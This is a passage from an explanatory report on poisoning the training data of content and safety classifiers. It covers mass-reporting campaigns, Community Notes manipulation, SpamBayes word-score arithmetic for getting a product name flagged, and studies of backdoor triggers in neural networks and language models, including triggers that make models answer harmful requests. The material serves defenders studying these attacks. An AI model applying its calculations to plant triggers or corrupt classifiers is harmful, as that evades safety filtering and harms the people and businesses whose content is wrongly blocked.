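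Jigsaw's later service, the Perspective API, had a much more direct route into training. It let other websites send in comments and receive scores for qualities such as toxicity. It also had a method for sending scores back, which Google described in the service's technical definition as "Suggest comment scores as training data." Each submission contained a comment and a label, which was the score the sender claimed it deserved, such as 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic. The sender could also mark exactly which words the score applied to.

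The sender could also name an online community, so that Google could train a model for that community. Such a model would probably have learned from fewer examples than the main one, so the same number of false suggestions would have produced a higher poisoning rate. Senders needed a key or a login token, which made them less anonymous than visitors to a public web form. The definition does not explain how Google checked or weighted their suggestions. The method was an exposed channel, but no public report describes anyone abusing it.

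According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. It stopped accepting usage requests in February. Publishers who still depend on Perspective need a replacement, and some may be tempted to train one on their own readers' reports.

### Mass reporting

Political and religious groups have used report buttons to silence people. Facebook's parent company, Meta, calls this mass reporting and began developing a policy against it in early 2021. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members submitted hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against a target. Radio Free Asia reported in *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* that the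 government responded by saying the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim the broadcaster called false.

Meta had already removed a separate Vietnamese group, called E47, that July. E47 had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to Pearson's Reuters article *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, described a larger network in Indonesia, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages that worked together to file false reports of hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. Most of the reports were about people in Indonesia, primarily in the Wahhabi Muslim community. Members replaced letters with numbers when they posted about their targets, apparently so that a search for a target's name would not reveal the plan.

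Some members also fabricated evidence. They created fake accounts in the names of real people, then used those accounts to report the real people as impostors. A moderator who compared the two accounts would have found an impersonation and had to work out which account was the original. Someone who submits a fake chat could likewise add screenshots or a second "witness" from another account.

The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them. A service that looks only for fake accounts will miss much of such a campaign, because many participants are real people who are lying. Their involvement also makes it harder to punish the network without silencing innocent users, so Meta's investigators first examine these networks by hand and later use what they learn to build automated detection.

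The networks gamed a complaints system. Meta had direct access to the accounts and the complaints they filed, so its evidence that the campaigns existed is good, although outsiders can't check it. Neither threat report gives the number of people who wrongly lost posts or accounts, or connects the false complaints to the training of a classifier. A false complaint could affect training if a hurried moderator upheld it and the company later trained a classifier on its moderators' decisions. The complaint would then become a wrong label that appeared to have a professional's approval.

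### Community Notes, where the count is itself a model

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, was designed to resist crude voting campaigns. Contributors write notes to correct misleading posts, and they rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

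The algorithm tries to explain each rating that a user *u* gives to a note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average over all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the user's general leniency and *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of the note. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user's viewpoint and the note's slant on a single scale, which in practice tends to separate political camps. The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. If only one camp likes a note, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ accounts for the high ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note needs an *i*ₙ above about 0.40 to appear in public, and Truong and colleagues add that its slant must not be too strong.

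In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed how a few accounts could fake this agreement. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes at X's parent company xAI, so they knew the system well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In the attack, each account first rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so an attacker can train a model to predict from a note's text which side will like it. Once the accounts appear to hold a range of opinions, they all rate the target note as helpful.

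In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. Their 10,000 ratings were less than 0.01% of the 126.9 million in the data. The researchers also calculated that up to 10.7% of notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median helpfulness score needed fewer than ten more ratings to cross the threshold.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. For a single note, the algorithm roughly fits a straight line to the ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The note's score, *i*ₙ, is the line's height at the centre. If most of the note's supporters are on the right, a "not helpful" rating from the far right pulls that end of the line down, which may raise the line at the centre. The algorithm then attributes less of the note's support to partisanship and more to quality.

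These results apply to the core algorithm and a fixed set of ratings. X's full system also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds back provisionally helpful notes while it gathers more ratings. The researchers have since added defences to it.

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite goal, keeping helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters marked down every note they considered helpful, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. These raters did not have to coordinate. In other simulations, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the notes it targeted.

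X's code discards raters who often disagree with the final decisions, and this filter caused the collapse it was supposed to prevent. While bad raters were scarce, they disagreed often and the filter removed most of them. Beyond about 12%, they had enough influence to change the decisions, so their ratings matched the outcome and the filter no longer removed them. An operator who judges labellers by their agreement with the majority runs the same risk.

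The exact threshold is less certain. Truong and colleagues ran only one simulation for each combination of settings in that test, and with realistic numbers of ratings, the algorithm already suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes when every rater was honest. On the real platform, 12% of all contributors would also be a very large group. Attacking one note is far easier than breaking the whole system, since Selvam and colleagues needed fewer than ten well-placed ratings for some notes.

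According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second learned model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main algorithm has evaluated them. Requiring fewer ratings may help good notes appear, but it could also give each false rating more weight.

Community Notes falls between a vote count and a classifier. Its algorithm trains on users' ratings, so the attackers' early votes corrupt what it learns about their accounts. But it scores only notes that people have rated, so it can't carry a planted error over to a new note as a poisoned text classifier can. Both studies are strong evidence of a weakness, although neither describes a real campaign that exploited it.

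### Who the attackers were

| Case | What the false votes or posts affected | Size | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotmail, 2010 (alleged) | Statistics, then a decision by staff | Millions of new accounts | Microsoft's lawsuit |
| Large webmail provider, 2011 | Labels and sender reputation | 1.1 million suspect accounts | Researchers clustered the votes |
| Operation Google, 2016 | No known effect on the classifier | Unknown | Participants planned it on a public board |
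| CNN app, 2017 | Average ratings | Thousands of ratings | Google described it |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Reports aimed at training; effect unknown | At least four large attempts | Google described it |
| Vietnam, 2021 | Complaints | Up to thousands per target | Meta's investigation |
| Indonesia, 2022 | Complaints | About 2,800 accounts, groups and pages | Meta's investigation |

In the email cases, spammers wanted false negatives because they profit when their messages arrive. They needed enormous numbers of votes to outweigh those of honest users on the same mail. Participants in the social media campaigns mostly wanted false positives. They were government supporters, religious opponents or people with a grudge against a company, and many could use accounts they already had.

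No case here involves a named company attacking a competitor; Bursztein's black-market post comes closest. Companies may rarely try this because they have more to lose than an anonymous spammer, but these cases are a poor sample for judging that. Almost all of them became known because they were huge or because the participants talked in public, so a rival who quietly sent 100 false excerpts to a form might never be noticed.

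Clustering worked on the webmail votes because many accounts kept behaving alike over four months. An attacker who uses each account once and then abandons it leaves no voting history to compare. The operator would have to look for similarities in the submissions themselves, such as their wording, their timing or a product they all mention.

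## Estimate how many false submissions get harmless content blocked

Spammers who voted "not spam" had to outnumber the honest users who received the same mail. A rival who wants a classifier to treat one product's name as a sign of manipulation only has to outnumber the harmless training examples that mention the name. A small product may have five such examples, in which case about 20 false submissions would make the name strong evidence of manipulation in a classifier that counts words. Damaging the classifier's accuracy in general takes many more submissions, or much longer ones.

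### How SpamBayes scores a word

The SpamBayes formula is simple enough to work these numbers out by hand. Robinson describes the method, much of which he proposed, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. For chat excerpts, the raw word score described earlier is *p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*), where *b* is the share of manipulative training excerpts that contain the word and *g* is the share of harmless ones that do.

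The formula uses shares, so the score doesn't depend on how many examples of each class the operator has. A rival who submits a thousand manipulative excerpts that never mention the product can therefore only lower the product's score or leave it unchanged.

Smoothing then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value:

*f* = (*s* × *x* + *n* × *p*) / (*s* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, of either class, that contain the word. The filter assumes a score of *x* for a word it has never seen, and *s* is the weight of that assumption, measured in examples. Robinson suggests starting with *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, which amounts to adding one imaginary example with a neutral score. A word found in a single spam message and no legitimate ones then scores 0.75, and one found in 20 spam messages and no legitimate ones scores 0.98. Smoothing therefore moderates the score when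 a harmless word appears in one or two spam messages by accident, but it does very little when someone deliberately submits 20 messages containing the word.

### Common words and rare names

In the form with 5,000 manipulative and 5,000 harmless excerpts, a common word occurs in 500 of the harmless ones and 50 of the manipulative ones. Its raw score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 0.09, so the classifier treats it as a sign that an excerpt is harmless. To raise the score to 0.50, a rival must send 500 false submissions that contain the word. It would then occur in 550 of 5,500 manipulative excerpts, the same 10% as in the harmless class.

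A small product's name occurs in five harmless excerpts and no manipulative ones, so its raw score is 0. After 20 false submissions, the name occurs in 20 of 5,020 manipulative excerpts, or 0.4%, compared with 0.1% of harmless ones. This raises its raw score to 0.80, which smoothing lowers only to 0.79.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of false submissions, *k*, needed to raise any word to a target score *t*:

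*k* = *M* × (*r* × *g* − *b*) / (1 − *r* × *g*), where *r* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

*M* is the number of manipulative excerpts before the attack. For a target of 0.80, *r* is 4, because the word must become four times as common in the manipulative class as in the harmless one.

| | Harmless excerpts with the word | Manipulative excerpts with it | False submissions to reach 0.50 | To reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
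| Common word | 500 | 50 | 500 | 3,250 |
| Well-known product | 40 | 40 | none | about 124 |
| Small product | 5 | 0 | 5 | about 20 |

Very common words sometimes can't reach the target. A word in 90% of harmless excerpts can't score above 0.53, even if every manipulative excerpt contains it. By default, SpamBayes ignores every word with a near-neutral score, between 0.4 and 0.6, as Peters (2003) explained in *Back to language issue (long)*, a message to the project's mailing list.

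A product launched last week is even easier to get blocked. Its name does not appear in the training set, so its score starts at the neutral 0.5, with no harmless examples to outweigh. One false submission raises the smoothed score to 0.75, and two raise it to 0.83. Competitors also have the most reason to attack a new product's reputation early, before many honest users have mentioned it.

These figures count submissions that reach the training set with the label the rival wants. If one false excerpt in five gets that far, the rival has to send 100 to place 20. But if the operator rewrites each new submission as 20 variants and doesn't do the same for older examples, one accepted excerpt is enough.

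By the same formula, raising the number of harmless excerpts that mention the small product from 5 to 80 would bring its score back down to 0.20. The operator could do this for one product in an afternoon, but has to know which product needs it.

### From word scores to a verdict

A name that scores 0.79 doesn't get a conversation blocked by itself. SpamBayes takes up to 150 of a message's most informative words and combines their scores with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. For *m* words with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, it calculates

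*H* = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2*m* degrees of freedom exceeds −2 ln(*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ)

In plain terms, *H* measures how surprising such a small product of scores would be if the scores were random. Several innocent words, with scores near 0, make the product tiny and push *H* towards 0. The filter then repeats the calculation with 1 − *f* in place of each *f* and calls the result *S*, which falls towards 0 when a message contains several suspicious words. The verdict score is

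*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

The verdict is near 1 for spam and near 0 for legitimate mail. When a message has strong evidence of both, *H* and *S* are both near 0 and the verdict is about 0.5. Robinson's example is a person who forwards a spam message to a friend to discuss it. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that people usually agree that the messages the filter marks "unsure" are hard to classify.

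If someone asks an assistant a short question in which the small product's name is the only informative word, the verdict score equals the word score, 0.79, which falls in the "unsure" range. But the rival can also put the maker's name and the name of a special feature in all 20 excerpts. If those words are equally rare, each also scores 0.79, and a question containing all three gets a verdict score of just over 0.90. The filter counts the three words as separate evidence, although they all came from the same 20 submissions.

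A longer conversation is less likely to be blocked. If it also contains nine mildly innocent words that score 0.2 each, the verdict is 0.04 with the product's name alone and about 0.1 with all three planted words, both of which count as harmless. The attack would block brief questions about the product but not long chats that mention it in passing. An operator who checks only a few long conversations could miss the damage.

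### What the 2008 attacks achieved

Nelson and colleagues ran the original experiment on this formula, using a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron. Their attacker could write anything in the body of an email but couldn't choose its headers.

Since the filter scores each word separately, adding a word to an attack email never weakens the email's effect on the scores of its other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this in what they called a dictionary attack, using two word lists: an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words from the Usenet discussion groups. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails containing the Usenet list (1% of the training set) caused the filter to misfile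 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then be better off without the filter.

The formula shows why 1% was enough. Adding 101 emails to 5,000 spam messages raises the share of spam containing each listed word by about two percentage points. The score of a word found in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam rises only from 0.09 to 0.23, but the score of a word found in 0.1% of legitimate mail and no spam rises from 0 to 0.95. The dictionary attack raises the scores of thousands of rare words at once, and rare words are often the best evidence that an email is legitimate.

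However, this attack requires much more text than the message count suggests. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as much text as the original training set. If a form accepted at most 500 words per excerpt, a rival would have to send about 18,000 excerpts to include each of 90,000 words 101 times.

The focused attack needs far less text because it aims at one email. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends spam that includes them. Nelson and colleagues note that the competing bids the contractor wants hidden may follow a common template, which makes their words easier to guess. In their test, the filter trained on 5,000 messages and the attacker sent 300 more. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. In a separate test, the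 attacker guessed half the words, and 100 attack emails caused the target to be misfiled 32% of the time.

These percentages are rough because the researchers used only 20 target emails. The researchers also describe the 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training set of 5,000, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so either the count or the percentage is presumably a misprint. If the percentage is correct, the attack used 800 emails.

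The rival with a false excerpt doesn't have to guess in this way. Focused attacks were also harder to stop than dictionary attacks. A test that rejects training examples that reduce the filter's accuracy caught every dictionary attack email but couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

### The limit on average accuracy, and why one product can still fail

A better learner than SpamBayes might resist more poisoning, but Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learner, however much data and computing power it has. If an attacker controls a share of the examples equal to *e* / (1 + *e*) or more, no learner can guarantee an error rate below *e*. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.10 / 1.10, or 9.1%.

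The proof uses two situations that produce identical training data. Both involve two unusual kinds of conversation, A and B. In the first situation, A is manipulative and B is harmless, and in the second, the reverse is true. The operator collects 1,000 genuine manipulative excerpts, 900 obvious and 100 unusual. In the first situation, the unusual ones are of kind A, and the attacker adds 100 of kind B. In the second, they are of kind B, and the attacker adds 100 of kind A. Either way, the manipulative class contains 900 obvious excerpts, 100 of kind A and 100 of kind B. The attacker does the same to the harmless class. No learner can distinguish the two situations from this data, so in at least one of them it risks misjudging 10% of a class. The attacker contributed 100 of the 1,100 examples in each class, or 9.1%.

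The attacker in this proof corrupts both classes. The proof as it stands doesn't cover an operator who takes only manipulative examples from the public and gathers the harmless ones itself, because that operator could use the clean harmless examples to tell the two situations apart. The limit is also a worst case, so an attacker with 9.1% of the data can't necessarily cause 10% error in a given classifier.

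Below the limit, a guarantee is possible but may require a lot of computing time and data. For the finite families of rules they study, Kearns and Li show that a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training examples keeps its error below *e* if it has enough data and the malicious share is under *e* / 4. Finding that rule may take impractically long. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed also grows steeply as the malicious share approaches the limit, in part with the inverse square of the remaining gap.

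This guarantee doesn't protect the small product. Twenty false excerpts among 5,020 labelled "manipulative" are a malicious share of 0.4%, so a learner with the guarantee could keep its error rate below about 1.6%. But the product appears in only 0.1% of harmless excerpts, so the classifier could flag every harmless excerpt that mentions it and still stay far below that limit. Kearns and Li observe that a learner may in effect ignore very rare examples because they add so little to its error. Ignoring them is reasonable when the aim is good average accuracy, but it gives no protection to a company whose customers produce those examples.

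*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses an attacker who knows which input they want the classifier to get wrong. If the attacker can replace a share *η* of the training set, and some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to *η* × *d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures the learner's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

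*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses coin tosses to illustrate why *d* matters. A learner sees tosses of *d* coins, each with its own bias, and must predict the next toss of one of them. The attacker may alter a share *η* of all the tosses and alters only tosses of that coin. Since the coin accounts for only one toss in *d*, the attacker can alter a share of about *η* × *d* of its tosses. Similarly, if 10,000 excerpts cover 500 equally common products, each product has 20 excerpts, and an attacker who can alter 0.2% of the training set can alter all 20 excerpts about one product.

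Chornomaz and colleagues also showed that an attacker can do more damage when the data is noisy, meaning that no rule fits the clean data perfectly. The extra error the attacker can force then grows roughly with the square root of *d* × *η*. If *d* × *η* is 1%, its square root is 10%. These formulas leave out constant factors, and *d* is so large for a large neural network that they give no useful number. They still show why an operator should estimate the attacker's share of the examples about one product instead of judging the danger from the overall poisoning rate.

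### Were spam filters really poisoned?

Many people who built spam filters doubted that attackers could do this in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published tests and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He had written his own filter, POPFile, but he acknowledged that companies selling filters like SpamBayes tended to say that poisoning failed, while companies selling other kinds tended to say that it worked.

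His own experiment supports the "impractical" part of his verdict. He tried to weaken a filter's evidence against spam by sending it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

Much of the other evidence he reviewed concerned a different problem, in which spammers added innocent words to a message to try to get it past a filter. This doesn't corrupt the training data. In his tests, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. A paper by Wittel and Wu had reported more success against SpamBayes. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a message to the filter's developers, Montanaro (2004) couldn't see why, because the filter should have scored common dictionary words close to 0.5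 and ignored them. His objection makes sense for an attack on a filter that has stopped learning, but training on the attack emails as spam would change those words' scores. Nelson and colleagues later exploited this effect.

Graham-Cumming did find one earlier study of the relevant attack. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam that a filter used for training. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Because any attacker can guess common words, they proposed treating those words as untrustworthy and moving their scores towards neutral. This would weaken a dictionary attack, but it wouldn't protect a rare product name, which would count as trustworthy because few outsiders should know to use it.

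The sceptics' best argument came from Paul Graham, who popularised this type of filter. As Graham-Cumming recounts, Graham argued in 2002 that the words that most strongly mark a person's mail as innocent, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for every recipient, and that spammers have no way to learn them. That was a good defence for a filter trained on one person's mail, but a public classifier uses one vocabulary for everyone, and product names are meant to be publicly known.

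Retraining can protect a filter from attackers who use innocent words to get spam delivered, but it can help a rival who wants a name to look suspicious. Graham-Cumming cites tests in which retraining defeated every attack of the first kind that was tried, even when some of the new training data was poisoned. It worked by making the filter treat the attackers' words as weaker evidence of legitimate mail, and the rival wants the same change for the name.

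Experience in the field also seemed to support the sceptics. The filter developer Justin Mason (2008) responded to Nelson and colleagues in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. He said their attack was very similar to the one in the 2004 report he had co-written, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He also wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one. Such a limit would weaken the dictionary attack, which relies on messages containing a large amount of text.

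Mason's observation is good evidence that dictionary attacks were rare, because emails containing tens of thousands of words are hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, because those emails look like ordinary spam and the only symptom is that a few messages from one sender go missing. Spammers also had little reason to try either attack, since they earn money when their own mail arrives and gain only indirectly when someone else's doesn't, whereas a competitor has a direct motive to block a rival's mail.

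Bursztein's later account of Gmail settled part of the dispute by showing that spammers had tried to corrupt training data by 2017, although their aim was to get their own spam through. There is no public case of a competitor poisoning a spam filter so that it learned to block a chosen company's mail. The claim that outsiders can do this rests on experiments and on the arithmetic, which are both sound for filters that count words.

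### How far this applies to neural classifiers

Modern safety classifiers are mostly neural networks, which seem harder to damage broadly than simple models. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), most research on broad attacks had targeted simple models, and an early attempt on neural networks lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Lu, Kamath and Yu later designed attacks that worked on neural networks, using methods that can generate tens of thousands of poisoned examples together (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022). A rival who can only submit examples through a web form is unlikely to manage that. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that even for simple models, the damage varies greatly between standard datasets.

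Attacks on one small group apply much better here. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added mislabeled examples that resembled a chosen subgroup of the data. In a set of 25,000 training images, 126 false examples produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. The attacker knew none of the training examples, only similar data, which is roughly what a rival can collect from public chats.

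Their results also suggest that the word-count arithmetic is too simple for neural networks. In one test, a small network predicted people's incomes from census data, and the researchers added one false example for every genuine member of a subgroup. Errors rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup, but by an average of only 15 points across the ten worst-hit. Doubling the number of false examples reduced the largest increase to 25 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested more subgroups and confirmed that some are much easier to poison than others. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the classifier already has low confidence in its predictions for some groups, so a small shift can change them. The same might be true of conversations about sales, dieting or debt, since honest advice on those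 subjects can sound like pressure.

Attackers can target names in neural text classifiers too. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), between 1 and 50 poisoned examples made a model judge text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", to be positive. None of the poisoned examples contained the phrase, so an operator who searched the training set for it would not have found them. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), examples that taught a language model to associate "James Bond" with positive reviews also led it to classify insults containing the name as not toxic. A word-count filter can't transfer an association from one task to another like this. Both attacks produced misses when the text was harmful, but poisoning can also get harmless text flagged. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues poisoned 1% of a neural jailbreak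 classifier's training set and made it flag 98% of harmless queries naming one product and 19% of those naming a similar one.

The kind of false excerpt probably matters more for a neural network than for SpamBayes. SpamBayes counts words, so it raises the name's score by the same amount whatever else the excerpt contains. A network trained on a plainly manipulative dialogue can fit the label using the manipulation, and the name may have little effect. If the excerpt is an ordinary chat wrongly labelled "manipulative", the name may be the only thing that distinguishes it from the harmless examples. If operators adopt submitters' labels, it is therefore likely to take fewer false excerpts than the formula predicts to get harmless content blocked. It may take more if they check every label.

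An operator can measure that margin on a copy of the pipeline. They can invent a product, write a few dozen harmless excerpts that mention it, and put five of them in the training set with correct labels. They can then train separate versions with 5, 20 and 80 wrongly labelled excerpts about the product, and count how many of the remaining harmless excerpts each version flags. Because results vary so much between subgroups, the test should include several invented products in different kinds of conversation, with both correctly and wrongly labelled excerpts for each.

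## Judge the risk of hidden triggers

A rival who wants a classifier to treat a product's name as manipulation has to target a word that honest people also write, so an operator can find the damage by testing conversations about that product. An attacker who wants harmful content to get through can plant a backdoor triggered by a pattern that almost nobody else uses, such as an invented phrase or odd punctuation.

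*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's goal by comparing a classifier trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data. The attacker wants both classifiers to give the same output on every ordinary input. When the attacker adds the trigger to a harmful input, the poisoned classifier should let it through, even though the clean one would still flag it.

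Secret triggers are mainly a way to cause misses, because they are useful only to someone who controls the content the classifier will judge. Malware authors can put a trigger in their own files, and the vendor of a manipulative assistant can have it include one in its replies. A rival who wants to cause false alarms on a competing product can't insert an invented phrase into strangers' conversations with it. The rival needs something those strangers already write, and the product's name is the obvious choice.

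### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Operators usually measure accuracy on examples they kept out of training. If none of those examples contains the trigger, a backdoored classifier scores as well as a clean one, however large the test set is.

A backdoor can even raise the classifier's test score. If the operator tests on a random tenth of everything it has collected, including public submissions, and some of the attacker's examples end up in that test set with the labels the attacker wanted, the test counts the planted errors as correct answers. A trusted test set avoids this problem, but it won't contain the trigger, so it won't reveal the backdoor.

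Testing each slice separately doesn't solve the problem. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, built a check that retests a small sample from every known malware family after each round of training. It detected up to 99.23% of attacks that hid a whole family, but did poorly against attacks that hid one marked file, because the classifier still recognised other files in the same family.

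### When the number of examples matters more than their share

It seems natural to expect honest data to dilute a poison. For a new trigger, it may not. Suppose a word that a filter like SpamBayes has never seen appears in ten examples labelled "harmless". No harmful example contains it, so its raw score is 0, and smoothing adds one imaginary example with a neutral score:

(1 × 0.5 + 10 × 0) / (1 + 10) = 0.045

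This calculation does not use the size of the training set. Ten examples are 0.1% of a set of 10,000 and 0.001% of a set of a million, but the word's score is 0.045 in both.

Honest examples offset an attack on a word only if they contain it, so a word already in use is harder to manipulate than a new one. If the word occurs in 1% of 5,000 harmful examples and 1% of 5,000 harmless ones, an attacker needs about 160 more harmless-labelled examples containing it to lower its score from 0.5 to 0.2. With ten times as much honest data, the attacker needs about 1,600.

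A low score for one trigger word creates only a weak backdoor. If a manipulative excerpt contains the trigger and ten words that score 0.9 each, the filter still gives it a verdict score of about 0.997 and flags it. A neural network is a better target because it can learn that the trigger overrides all other evidence, while a filter that counts words can only weigh the trigger against that evidence.

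Experiments on neural networks have also found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's, because the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

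They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught an eight-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they mixed them with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples or 100,000.

Those attackers had more control than someone filling in a public form. They wrote every poisoned example in full, including the model's answer, which is like choosing the label as well as the text. Nobody screened the examples, and the models generated text instead of classifying it. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers matched each poisoned example with one harmful request without the trigger, which the model correctly refused. Only the unrelated, harmless data grew a hundredfold, so the tests don't show what a hundredfold increase in refused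 harmful requests would do.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a few dozen examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the type of safety classifier Anthropic uses, whatever the size of the training set. However, it assumed the attacker was an insider with access to the training data.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine how well an attack works. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack on language models, in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both mixes were 40% poisoned, and the researchers concluded that their attack depended on the percentage. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because 2,000 examples may already have been enough to produce the full effect. But it is a good reason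 not to treat 250, or any other number, as a universal threshold.

Larger models may also learn more from the same poisoned data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. In two of their three tests, larger models learned significantly more of the unwanted behaviour. In the third, which involved a backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. One family of models, Gemma 2, probably showed the reverse trend. All the models were text generators too, and the researchers chose the answers in the poisoned examples. Still, an operator who switches to a larger model should repeat any poisoning tests instead of relying on the old results.

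### How clean data can strengthen a trigger

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%. The network classified at most 0.3% of the unpatched test digits as 7, so an ordinary test would have shown almost nothing wrong.

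In the first version, the network could have linked the label "7" to either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The clean images ruled out the shapes. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 in their place lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the effect came from the contrast, not the extra data.

The same thing happened in language models. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, with a particular first name attached to each request. A second model trained on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers expanded the training data with 100,000 lists generated without the German instruction or the name, the second model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the other test prompts.

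Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for the share *L* of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c* / *n*ₚ + *c* / (*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of *q* ranges from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for clean examples that match them in everything but the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training is biased against linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, so a model trained only on poisoned data links the behaviour to the task.

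With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | Share of the behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 3% |

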